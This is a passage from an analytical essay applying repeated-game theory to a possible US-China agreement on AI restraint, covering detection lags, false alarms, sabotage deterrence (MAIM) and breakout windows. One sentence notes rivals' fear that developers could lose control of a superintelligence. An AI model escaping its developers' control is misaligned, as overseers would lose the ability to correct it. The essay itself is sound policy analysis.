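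This matters for Washington now, because the US Constitution bars Donald Trump from winning another term and the current one ends in January 2029. Suppose a leader has 25 months left, weights each month equally and cares about nothing after them. Under the standard payoffs, defection gains 2 points in every month it stays hidden and loses 2 in every month after discovery. The leader comes out ahead if defection stays hidden for more than half of the time remaining, so a 13-month detection lag is enough. With a year left, a seven-month lag would be enough.

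Real leaders usually care about their party and their reputation, so this overstates the danger. But *War and the Reelection Motive* (2013), which covers 48 democracies with term limits, finds that leaders in their final term were more likely to start international conflicts than those who could still run again. This supports the concern only indirectly, because starting a military dispute differs from secretly breaking an agreement.

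A successor might abandon the agreement altogether. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, argue that new leaders may change course when they represent different interests from their predecessors, but that democratic elections and policymaking rules limit how far they go. According to Rice University's *New Rice book*, their study covered leadership changes worldwide from 1918 to 2018 and found that democracies had more consistent foreign policies. An American commitment might therefore be more likely to outlast the president who made it than the frequency of elections suggests. Xi Jinping faces no term limit, which lengthens the horizon while he is in power, but a change of leader in Beijing could bring a sharper break.

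Elections can affect a deal before anyone votes. Melnick and Smith (2022), in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, model leaders who bargain knowing that a rival may later control the policy. One response to turnover is to punish the leader rather than the country. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* analyses a rule under which foreign governments refuse to cooperate with a leader they have caught cheating until that leader leaves office. Voters then have a reason to remove the leader, and cooperation can restart under a successor. The threat does little to deter a president who is about to leave office or a leader whom citizens cannot vote out.

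Fear of war weakens an agreement more than an election does, because it affects both sides of the formula. A government that expects to fight over Taiwan within a few years has less reason to value restraint after that point, so its δ falls. It would also gain more from a lead in military AI, so T rises.

Fearon showed that states which expect to live with an agreement for a long time have more reason to hold out for better terms, so the long shadow of the future that makes a deal enforceable can also delay it. If states think nobody could enforce any deal, they have no reason to negotiate seriously. Two governments that talk only about incidents and testing may have little interest in limits, or may doubt that they could police them.

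### Breaking the bargain into small steps

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, showed how small steps of the kind Jervis recommended could make a bargain less tempting to break. Suppose two people each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other gives the same. Whoever pays first could lose a million. If they pay in small instalments instead, each can stop as soon as the other does, so neither risks more than one instalment. Cheating is also less tempting, because the cheat saves only one instalment and loses all the cooperation still to come.

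The remedy works because it shrinks the gain from defection by a greater proportion than the loss from punishment. Shrinking both by the same proportion would leave both formulas unchanged. When T = 15, a defector gains 12 points a month. If the agreement is split into six equal parts, and a country can secretly break only one at a time while discovery ends all six, defection gains 2 points a month and still risks the whole benefit of the agreement. The required chance of detection then falls from 32 to 5 per cent a month, and the tolerable lag grows from three months to 13.

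AI restraint fits this pattern badly in one respect. Nobody can take back an instalment paid to the Red Cross, but a country has to renew its restraint every month. Once all six parts are in force, it could break them all together and gain the full 12 points. Small steps would let the two governments build some trust, but the temptation to defect at the end would be just as large unless the steps were hard to reverse in secret. Opening data centres to inspectors one at a time would make secret reversal hard at those sites, since a government would have to expel the inspectors before misusing the site, but it would do nothing about undeclared sites.

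Some of the candidate rules are easier to divide into small steps than others. Incident reports suit Schelling's method well because they come one at a time and a side usually gains little by hiding one. The two governments could also exchange test results model by model. A pause on frontier training could run for a month and renew only if both sides were satisfied, but this would limit the risk to a month's progress only if each side could detect a secret training run within that month. If detection takes six months, a side will have renewed the pause several times before it learns that the other never stopped training.

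A compute ceiling is harder to divide, because a half-trained model may be worth little and the finished one a great deal. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) say that almost having a nuclear bomb is likewise of little value. They think AI offers steady benefits along the way but may also have tipping points. Governments can trade the steady benefits bit by bit, but not a breakthrough that arrives all at once.

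Stafford and Trager instead propose a deal in which the leading country shares some of its discoveries and the lagging country gives up pursuing the most dangerous technology. In their model, paying the laggard to stay out would fail because the leader would stop paying once it was too far ahead to be caught. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep honouring the deal. The deal can survive imperfect monitoring, but when the rewards for winning are high, it works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large. It would also require the US to share AI research with China while it currently withholds chips from it.

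Small steps also take time. If each side must confirm that the other has complied with one step before taking the next, and each confirmation takes six months, a ten-step agreement needs five years. Only four steps would fit into the rest of Trump's term.

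## False alarms and evidence only one side can see

A monitor that misses most violations can still deter them if every violation it reports is real, but no intelligence agency can guarantee that. An analyst may mistake a cloud-computing site for a training centre, or an informant may lie. A government that punishes every reported violation will therefore sometimes punish a rival that kept to the limit.

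### How one mistake becomes a feud

Suppose Washington and Beijing both play tit-for-tat and have kept to a limit for years. One month, Washington wrongly concludes that Beijing has cheated, and the next month it defects in return. Beijing sees a real American defection and copies it the month after that. Washington returns to restraint that same month, because it saw Beijing comply the month before. From then on, the two take turns defecting, each copying the other's last move.

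While the two countries alternate retaliation, each averages 2.5 points a month. Only another error can end the cycle, and that error is as likely to push both into constant defection as to restore restraint. Constant defection also lasts until one of them makes an error. Over a long period, the two countries spend a quarter of their time in mutual restraint, half in alternating retaliation and a quarter in mutual defection. Their average payoff is 0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25 points a month, the same as if each chose its move by tossing a coin.

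Rarer errors delay the damage without reducing the long-run loss. If each government misreads 1 per cent of the other's moves, the first feud starts after about 50 months on average and lasts about another 50. Tit-for-tat could still win when Axelrod reran his tournament with errors because it only had to outscore the other programs.

The mathematician Karl Sigmund and his former student Martin Nowak published a remedy in 1992. They simulated a population of strategies that made errors and multiplied according to their scores. The eventual winner was generous tit-for-tat, which always answers cooperation with cooperation but forgives some defections at random. According to Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, it could win only after strict tit-for-tat, which later disappeared, had driven out the constant defectors.

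The right amount of forgiveness depends on the payoffs. Let g be the probability of forgiving a defection, and ignore discounting for now. A rival that defects once and then cooperates gains T − R = 2, but with probability 1 − g it is punished for one round and loses R − S = 3. Defecting once brings no net gain on average if 3(1 − g) ≥ 2, so g can be at most one-third. A rival that defects in every round gets 5 when forgiven and 1 when not, an average of 1 + 4g, which is no better than steady cooperation if g is at most one-half. The stricter limit applies, so the forgiveness rate for the standard payoffs is one-third. With δ at 0.95 it drops to about 30 per cent, the figure that the biology book *Frozen Evolution* gives for this strategy.

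When players forgive one-third of defections, a mistake leads to an average of three months of alternating defection, instead of 50. Two generous players who each make errors 1 per cent of the time average about 2.97 points.

A player can forgive one defection in three and still deter cheating only if it sees them all. At that rate the chance of punishment is two-thirds and a cheat exactly breaks even, so any chance of escaping notice makes cheating profitable. If Washington sees 80 per cent of Beijing's defections and forgives a share g of those, the chance of punishment is 0.8(1 − g), so g can be at most one-sixth. If it sees two-thirds or fewer, it cannot forgive any and still deter cheating. A government with poor intelligence therefore has the least room to forgive, although it makes the most mistakes and so most needs to.

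### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly good sensor can produce mostly false alarms if cheating is rare. Suppose a rival cheats in 5 per cent of quarters. A sensor catches 80 per cent of the cheating and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of honest quarters. Over 1,000 quarters, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival cheats | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Rival is honest | 95 | 855 | 950 |
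| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 alarms, 95 (about 70 per cent) are false. An official who hears that the sensor is "80 per cent accurate" could easily assume that most alarms are real.

A second sensor of the same quality would help a lot if its errors were independent. When both sensors raised an alarm, the rival would be cheating about 77 per cent of the time. But if two agencies rely on the same satellite image or the same defector, their errors aren't independent, and their two alarms count as one.

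The 5 per cent figure also depends on what the government does with the alarms. If it dismisses them because most are false, the rival can cheat more often. If it responds so firmly that the rival never cheats, every alarm will be false. The government must still punish the rival after these alarms, even though it believes the rival is honest, because the threat of punishment keeps the rival from cheating.

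### Punishing a rival that did not cheat

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models this problem in a cartel, where companies agree to restrict output to keep prices high. No company can see how much the others produce. They can all see the market price, which falls if a company overproduces or if demand is weak. The companies agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then resume the cartel.

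In the model's equilibrium, no company ever cheats, and they all know it. Weak demand causes every price war. The companies still fight each one, because if they overlooked low prices, each would gain by overproducing and blaming weak demand. They don't overproduce because extra output would raise the risk of a price war by just enough to cancel the profit. Green and Porter concluded that recurring price wars don't prove a cartel has failed, because the wars may be sustaining it.

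The same reasoning gives the shortest punishment that would protect an AI agreement. Suppose both governments see the same alarm, which sounds with probability q if one of them cheats and f if neither does. Each alarm leads to K quarters of mutual defection, after which restraint resumes. Let X be how much more the agreement is worth today than permanent mutual defection. It yields R − P extra in each quarter of restraint, but false alarms interrupt it, so

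X = (R − P)/(1 − δ + δf(1 − δ^K)).

An alarm costs each side (1 − δ^K)X, and cheating raises the chance of one from f to q. Cheating does not pay if T − R ≤ δ(q − f)(1 − δ^K)X. Substituting for X gives

**1 − δ^K ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/(δ[(q − f)(R − P) − f(T − R)]).**

A monthly δ of 0.95 is a quarterly δ of about 0.86. With the standard payoffs and the sensor above, the right-hand side is 0.28, and the shortest punishment that satisfies the condition is three quarters. Two governments that never cheated would show restraint for ten quarters on average, race for three, and then start again. They would average 2.54 points a quarter instead of 3. Under permanent punishment, the same two governments would lose the agreement for good after ten quarters on average.

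False alarms can also make deterrence impossible. If T is 9, a sensor that catches 80 per cent of cheating and never raises a false alarm can deter cheating with a punishment that lasts seven quarters. If the sensor has a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, no punishment is long enough, because the agreement breaks down so often that neither side has much to lose by cheating.

Green and Porter assume an industry that stays much the same over time, so its members know how often prices would be low even if no one cheated. AI changes too quickly for that assumption to hold. A jump in chip purchases that looked alarming in 2024 might be routine two years later, and neither government can know the false-alarm rate of a sensor it has just built.

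### Waiting for more evidence

Axelrod advised shortening the round so that punishment follows quickly. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, showed that this can backfire when the evidence is noisy. If players can respond sooner but don't learn any faster, they base each decision on less evidence.

Whether cooperation survives also depends on the kind of evidence players use. Bad news, such as the discovery of an undeclared data centre, comes more often when somebody is cheating, and cooperation based on it can survive even if players respond almost at once. Good news, such as a successful inspection, comes more often when everybody complies. Cooperation that depends on good news collapses as the time between responses shrinks, because a few days without a successful inspection are very weak evidence of cheating.

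Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce also found that players can do better if they receive their evidence in batches. Suppose the two governments look at the sensor's results only twice a year and punish only if it sounded in both quarters. An honest pair would trigger punishment in 1 per cent of half-years, while a country that cheated throughout would trigger it in 64 per cent. But a country that cheated in just one of the two quarters would face only an 8 per cent chance of punishment. With the standard payoffs, even permanent punishment would deter it only if it valued a payoff a year away at at least about 79 per cent of one today, compared with the 54 per cent assumed in the running example.

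Capitaine and colleagues turned this idea into explicit statistical tests and found a trade-off between protecting honest players and deterring cheats. One test updates its evidence after every round and can cap the chance that an honest player is ever punished, at 5 per cent for example, however long the game lasts. But it is proven to deter only players who cheat at a steady rate, and a country could cheat in bursts. Their alternative tests one block of rounds at a time and deters any pattern of cheating, but the risk of a false punishment builds up. A yearly test with a 1 per cent error rate has an 18 per cent chance of punishing an honest player within 20 years.

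Both tests need better data than Washington and Beijing have. In the model, all players see every action and are unsure only whether a sequence of actions fits the random mix they agreed on. A government that cannot see its rival's training runs has no such record to test.

### Evidence that cannot be shown

Green and Porter's cartel depends on public monitoring, in which everyone sees the same evidence. When the price falls, each company knows that a price war is starting, that the others know it too, and when it will end. Most intelligence is private, so each side sees only the evidence it has gathered itself.

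Suppose each government has its own sensor with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, and the two sensors' errors are unrelated. In 100 quarters in which both governments are honest, on average exactly one of them will see an alarm in 18 quarters, and both will see one in a single quarter. So when Washington gets a false alarm, there is a 90 per cent chance that Beijing has seen none. If Washington responds by abandoning the limit, Beijing knows only that it kept to the limit itself and Washington did not. Washington can say it has evidence, but a government that was cheating could say the same. Showing Beijing the intercepted message behind the alarm might convince it, but Beijing would then close the leak.

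Theory suggests that false alarms would make cooperation hard to sustain even if the two sides trusted each other. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) explain why in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*. If Washington is confident that Beijing is keeping to the limit, it should treat an alarm as noise, because retaliating would only provoke Beijing. But if it always does so, Beijing can cheat freely. A simple rule of cooperating until the first bad signal therefore undermines itself. Theorists have found ways to sustain some cooperation, but these require players to randomise in finely balanced proportions, and it is hard to imagine a government setting arms policy that way.

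Real cartels have tried to escape the problem by sharing private information. Aoyagi and colleagues cite research on cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins, whose members went to great lengths to show one another their sales figures. The companies in Naghizadeh and Liu's model similarly report their suspicions. Washington and Beijing could use their planned incident channel to ask about an alarm before acting on it. This would work only if neither side could gain by inventing suspicions or giving false answers.

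### What people do when signals are noisy

Laboratory subjects cope with noise better than the theory might suggest. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas at Harvard. After each round, the game had a seven in eight chance of continuing. A player could give up 2 points so that the other gained between 3 and 8, depending on the session. The computer sometimes reversed a player's choice. Players knew when the computer had reversed their own choice, but not when it had reversed the other player's, so they could not tell an accident from a betrayal.

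When cooperation was most valuable, subjects cooperated 78 per cent of the time when there were no errors, 82 per cent when the error rate was one in 16, and 59 per cent when it was one in eight. After a partner's first defection, 42 per cent kept cooperating when there were no errors, compared with 77 per cent when the error rate was one in 16. Many said afterwards that they had given the partner the benefit of the doubt.

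At the higher error rate, few subjects played tit-for-tat. More waited for two or three defections before punishing, and this earned them more. Given how the others played, a subject who punished only after two defections in a row could expect 29.7 points, compared with 29.0 for tit-for-tat and 21.0 for constant defection.

Players can exploit this kind of patience. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that a player who defected in the first round, and then punished only after two defections in a row, would have done slightly better still, though hardly anyone tried it. But some subjects reported cooperating at first and then defecting, hoping their partners would blame the computer. A government that passed off its cheating as plausible accidents would be doing the same thing.

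The result appears solid. The replication database FORRT records one attempt to repeat the experiment, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and lists it as successful.

Aoyagi and colleagues compared public and private evidence in an experiment with 206 subjects at New York University. The game had a nine in ten chance of continuing after each round. In one group, players saw each other's moves accurately. In the other two, they saw signals that were wrong 10 per cent of the time. The signals were public in one of these groups, where both players saw both signals, and private in the other.

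| | Accurate | Noisy and public | Noisy and private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Both players made the same choice | 72% | 71% | 66% |
| Estimated share using strategies that overlook a first bad signal | 33% | 48% | 51% |

Players still cooperated when their evidence was private. The gap between 58 and 46 per cent was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that making evidence public raises cooperation. Players with private signals were slightly worse at matching each other's choices, as theory predicts. About a fifth of them seem to have kept a running score between −2 and 2 and defected whenever it was below zero. The score rose with each good signal and fell with each bad one. In the version published in 2019, Aoyagi and colleagues concluded that such changes in strategy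 reduce the harm from noise.

Both experiments were more favourable to cooperation than an AI race would be. The subjects knew exactly how often errors occurred. In the New York game, a player gained only about a third as much by defecting against a cooperator as by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Under the standard payoffs the two gains are equal. In the Harvard session closest to those payoffs, players could give up 2 points to give their partner 4, and they cooperated 49 per cent of the time at an error rate of one in eight. When the partner received only 3, which made defection relatively more tempting, cooperation fell to 32 per cent. Neither experiment tested a temptation payoff anywhere near T = 15.

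### Answering an alarm with sabotage

In the punishment discussed so far, the other side responds to defection by dropping its own restraint. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a more drastic response, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang is a technology executive.

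Like Katzke and Futerman, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country close to building superintelligence would give its rivals reason to attack the project. They add that rivals would fear the developers losing control of the superintelligence. If every government expects such an attack, none has good reason to start a project. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the United States and China are already in this position, because large data centres are hard to protect from missiles and AI companies are easy to spy on.

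The sabotage could escalate in stages. A government would begin with espionage, then secretly degrade the rival's training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on its data centres or power plants. Missile strikes and wider hostilities would be the last resorts. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to know these stages in advance and to build its data centres far from cities. They also want governments to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer services.

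MAIM is meant to work where promises fail. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium as unworkable because each side would carry on for fear that the other was working in secret. But sabotage deters differently from reciprocity. Under permanent punishment, a 5 per cent monthly chance of detection was enough for the standard payoffs because a defector would lose all future cooperation. Researchers at RAND, led by Iskander Rehman, objected that a country that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. If so, a country might as well try, and the saboteur would have to catch nearly every attempt.

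False alarms also do more harm under MAIM. With the sensor described earlier, about seven in ten attacks would hit a country that had done nothing wrong. A government might still attack, since acting on an alarm with a 30 per cent chance of being right makes sense if missing a real bid for dominance would be more than about 2.4 times as bad as attacking by mistake. If it would be 100 times as bad, attacking would make sense even without an alarm, because there is still a 1.2 per cent chance that the rival is cheating undetected. Real bids for dominance may be much rarer than one quarter in 20, but a government will demand less evidence if it fears one more.

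Jason Ross Arnold argues against MAIM in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) because each side could misjudge the other's progress. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. Or it might watch chips and data centres closely and miss a new algorithm. Arnold adds that progress could come too fast for spies to report it, that work spread over many laboratories is hard to follow, and that spying on a rival's progress looks much like stealing its secrets. These problems could start a spiral in which each side expects an attack and so prefers to attack first.

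Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would push frightened governments towards early attacks even if no one had proposed MAIM. Agreed stages of escalation and inspections would at least give governments options short of a missile strike. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the move to superintelligence to take months or years once AI systems conduct research on their own, which would leave time to check the evidence again.

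The reply is persuasive about the source of the danger but does less to show that governments would interpret the evidence correctly. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line for MAIM, and argue that deterrence can also work with vague ones. For example, American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has used one to take down the US power grid. But autonomous research is among the hardest activities to observe from abroad, so even if rivals learn to respect a vague threshold, a government still has to decide whether they have crossed it.

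Covert sabotage would create false alarms of its own. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which gives an attacker cover. For the same reason, a developer whose run fails by accident may blame a foreign government. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage discourages a project no matter who the saboteur is. But a government that wrongly blames its rival may still retaliate, and the rival, knowing it did nothing, would see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack.

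## When one defection could end the game

Every punishment described so far comes in a later round. But if cheating gave Beijing an AI system that could disable American defences, there might be no later round in which Washington could punish Beijing. The threat of punishment would then protect the limit only if Washington acted before the system was ready.

### What a decisive lead takes away

Suppose a breakout succeeds unless the rival discovers it in time. If it succeeds, the country responsible collects T in every later month, because nobody can punish it any more. If the rival discovers it in time, both go back to racing and get P. Let q be the chance of discovery in time. Ignoring the months before the outcome, restraint is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − q)T + qP, and so

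**q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).**

Here a probability has to reach the fraction that the discount factor δ had to reach in the ordinary repeated game. The discount factor drops out because the winner's reward lasts as long as the punishment would have, so being more patient no longer helps.

With the standard payoffs, the rival needs a 50 per cent chance of discovering the breakout in time. At T = 15, it needs 86 per cent. These levels are harder to reach when the breakout is shorter. If it took a year, a monitor with a 6 per cent chance of discovery each month would reach 50 per cent, and that monthly chance is only slightly higher than the ordinary game required. If it took three months, the monitor would need a monthly chance of 21 per cent under the standard payoffs and 48 per cent at T = 15.

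### A finish that both sides can see coming

The prospect of a decisive lead can also undermine cooperation in earlier rounds. Cooperation unravels when both players know which round is the last, but Oye replied that governments generally do not know. In AI, they may not know the date but still believe that the last round is approaching.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race that ends when one country builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In each round, two countries choose between normal and accelerated development, and there is a fixed chance h that one of them builds AGI. Coming first is worth W more than coming second. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a chance x of coming first,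 where x is below one-half. Acceleration by either country makes a catastrophe more likely, so both face an expected loss c when AGI arrives.

If T, R and P are the payoffs in rounds without AGI, permanent punishment sustains restraint when

**(R − P)(1 − h)/h + c > h(½ − x)W + (1 − h)(T − P).**

The left side contains the future benefits of restraint and the cost avoided, while the right side contains the better odds of winning in this round and the ordinary gain from cheating. With the standard payoffs, W at 100, x at one-quarter and c negligible, restraint holds only if the chance of AGI arriving is below about 20 per cent a round. Raising W to 1,000 lowers that limit to about 8 per cent.

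Abraham and colleagues keep h constant and leave a changing h to future work. If h rises as research accumulates, two governments might foresee a round in which the prize outweighs everything they could still gain by cooperating. They would then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before it, and cooperation could start to unravel there. Uncertainty about when that round will come weakens this argument, as does the laboratory evidence that Friedman and Oprea's students cooperated even though they knew exactly when their game would end. But the last second of that game was worth no more than any other, whereas a race to AGI would have its largest prize at the end.

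### Promises the winner would not keep

The country ahead could try to reassure its rival by promising to share the benefits. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why such promises can fail even when both sides would gain from them.

Suppose two countries, A and B, have 100 points to divide this year and another 100 next year. This year A is strong enough to seize both years' points in a war, but it would lose 20 points by fighting and end up with 180. Next year B will be stronger and could keep all of that year's points. Both would prefer a peaceful split of 190 points for A and 10 for B. But B can hand over at most 100 points this year, and A knows that B will have no reason to hand over the other 90 once it is stronger, so A fights this year.

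The problem comes from the size and speed of the shift in power. If B gained strength slowly, A could still threaten it next year, so B would keep making concessions. *War as a Commitment Problem* finds the same mechanism behind preventive wars, first strikes and conflicts over assets that affect later bargaining power. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both states would prefer a guarantee to a costly war, but they know the guarantee would become worthless once the rising state was dominant.

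AI could produce a large and rapid shift in power. A government that expected to be at its rival's mercy in a year would have little trust in promises about what the rival would do afterwards, and might resort to sabotage while it still could. An agreement to hold back would prevent the shift, but only if each side could detect a secret violation early enough to respond.

### The price of enough warning

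In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how early defection must be detected and what the monitoring would cost. Two countries consider pausing work on more capable AI while continuing safety research, and one is six months ahead. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, they race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then decides whether to keep to the pause or secretly advance.

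The response window is the time available to discover a secret advance and answer it. If the monitors find the programme within the window, the other country restarts its own and the race resumes, but if they don't, the breakout succeeds.

Gan assigns survival a value of 1 and strategic control a value of 4. If both countries pause or both race, each gets half of that control. The probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither races, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Racing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

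| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (R) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out without an answer (T) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (P) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other breaks out (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. The threat to restart is also credible, because a country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by waiting.

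Deterrence requires a chance of discovery of (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent, over the whole window. At that chance, the expected payoff from attempting a breakout is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from keeping to the pause. The threshold is this low because a successful breakout yields only 0.7 more than restraint, while a discovered one yields 1.5 less.

A breakout at that threshold would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. This kind of deterrence works by making the gamble unattractive, so it offers little protection against a government that misjudges the odds or values victory more than in the model. If control were worth 10 instead of 4, the required chance of discovery would rise to 54 per cent.

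The cost of monitoring limits how much better the two countries could do. Suppose discoveries arrive at random at an average rate of m a month. The chance of at least one within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32 per cent when mw is 0.383. Reaching that chance within 12 months requires m to be at least 0.032, or about one discovery every 31 months. Gan sets the monitoring cost to each country at 27m, which is 0.86 at this rate. The agreement is then worth 1.64 to each, still more than the 1.0 from racing.

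Neither country would give up more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause, so m cannot exceed 1.5/27, or 0.056. Even if both gave up that entire gain, a breakout at the start of the pause would have a 51 per cent chance of success. To cut that chance to 10 per cent, each country would have to give up 5.2, more than three times its gain from the pause.

The amount needed to deter a breakout equals the most that each country would accept when 0.383/w = 0.056, which gives a window (w) of 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the two countries could still deter a breakout, but the amount needed would be so high that each would rather race.

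### Why the window shrinks during a pause

The follower in the model starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. At first, 81 per cent of its progress comes from methods that leak from the leader. The follower runs out of these methods as the gap closes, and then has to rely on its own slower research.

The pause freezes the capability of both countries' AI, but their stocks of chips keep growing. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, and four times the compute makes research twice as fast. A secret programme launched two years into the pause would therefore do research four times as fast as one launched at the start. The window shrinks only by about half in that time, because the leaked methods still supply part of the follower's progress at the same rate as before.

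| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Voluntary cooperation ends at month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.89 months. By month 24, both countries would refuse to pay for the monitoring because racing is worth 1.0.

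States in Powell's model can see power shifting between them, but in Gan's model the gap between the two countries' best systems is the same in month 24 as on the first day. A government that watched only that gap would not notice that its time to respond had halved.

The dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the values of survival and control without evidence to guide the choice, and the monitoring cost is also hypothetical. Gan assumes that the leader's own window for a secret breakout stays at 12 months. If that window instead shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, cooperation ends at month 12.4.

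The model covers one review period at a time rather than an endless repeated game, and a country that has broken out cannot change its mind or face punishment in a later agreement. Gan expects that repeated renewal could make cooperation easier, because each side would have more to lose. The model leaves out false alarms and evidence that only one side can see, both of which could make cooperation harder.

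### Closer rivals and cheaper monitoring

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |
| Equal capability and compute; a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
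| Equal capability and compute; an 18-month lead is decisive | 22.8 |
| The leader would win 60 per cent of control in a race | 2.9 |

A six-month lead gives much less warning if the follower has as many chips as the leader. The follower can then catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The two countries would never start cooperating at the original price of monitoring, but they could at half that price, because a window of 3.45 months would then be enough.

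When two countries have equally capable systems, any secret progress immediately puts one of them ahead, so monitoring can deter a breakout only if a small lead is not decisive. If six months of full-speed progress were enough to win, no agreement would hold at the original monitoring cost.

An unequal race is also harder to prevent. When the leader expects to win 60 per cent of control, the follower gains less from the pause and has more reason to gamble on a breakout. There must then be enough monitoring to deter the follower, but its small gain from the pause limits what it will pay for that monitoring.

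Monitoring may well become cheaper as inspectors gain experience, which would partly offset the growth in compute. But Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, and leaves out any harm from exposing military or commercial secrets during inspections.

### Restart dates and shared safety research

Negotiators could make the response standard stricter as the pause goes on. A promise to discover any breakout within ten months would be adequate at the start, when the follower would need a year to catch up. It would no longer be adequate by month 12, because the follower could then catch up in 8.61 months.

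The two countries could also agree on a date to resume development. If that date comes before a secret programme could catch up, the follower cannot overtake a leader that is still waiting. In the main example, a pause of just under 12 months would meet this condition without any monitoring, although the follower could still narrow the gap in secret. An immediate second pause would have to be shorter than about 8.6 months, because compute would have grown by then. It would also be safe only if inspectors first confirmed that the follower had not used the first pause to advance.

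Longer pauses therefore depend much more on detecting defection. Gan built the model partly to test Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. That five-year pause is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in the main example.

A third treaty term would require both countries to do the same amount of safety research and let each other verify it. In Gan's simulation, this lowers the probability of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent, a cut of about 32 per cent. (The match with the required chance of discovery is a coincidence.) The same proportional cut would lower the game's 10 per cent risk to 6.8 per cent and raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. The two countries could then pay for more monitoring while needing less of it. The shortest workable window would fall from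 6.89 to 5.44 months, and cooperation would last until month 25.5.

This benefit strengthens deterrence because only countries that keep to the agreement get it. Checking the safety research would add to the cost, but the agreement would still last longer than before as long as the cost of each unit of monitoring rose by no more than about 27 per cent.

A very dangerous race can make an agreement harder to enforce, even though fear of AI gives both sides a reason to sign one. In the simulation behind the example, the risk of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, compared with 40 per cent in the game. With the simulated risks, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter a breakout. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation is then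 possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4 at the original monitoring cost.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

All of this assumes that a country far enough ahead wins something its rival cannot take back. Hendrycks and colleagues think a sudden AI advance could "rupture the balance of power", and Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND list the sudden appearance of "decisive wonder weapons" among the security problems AGI could cause. Self-improving AI would make the assumption more plausible, because a lead of a few months could widen faster than the rival could copy the leader's advances.

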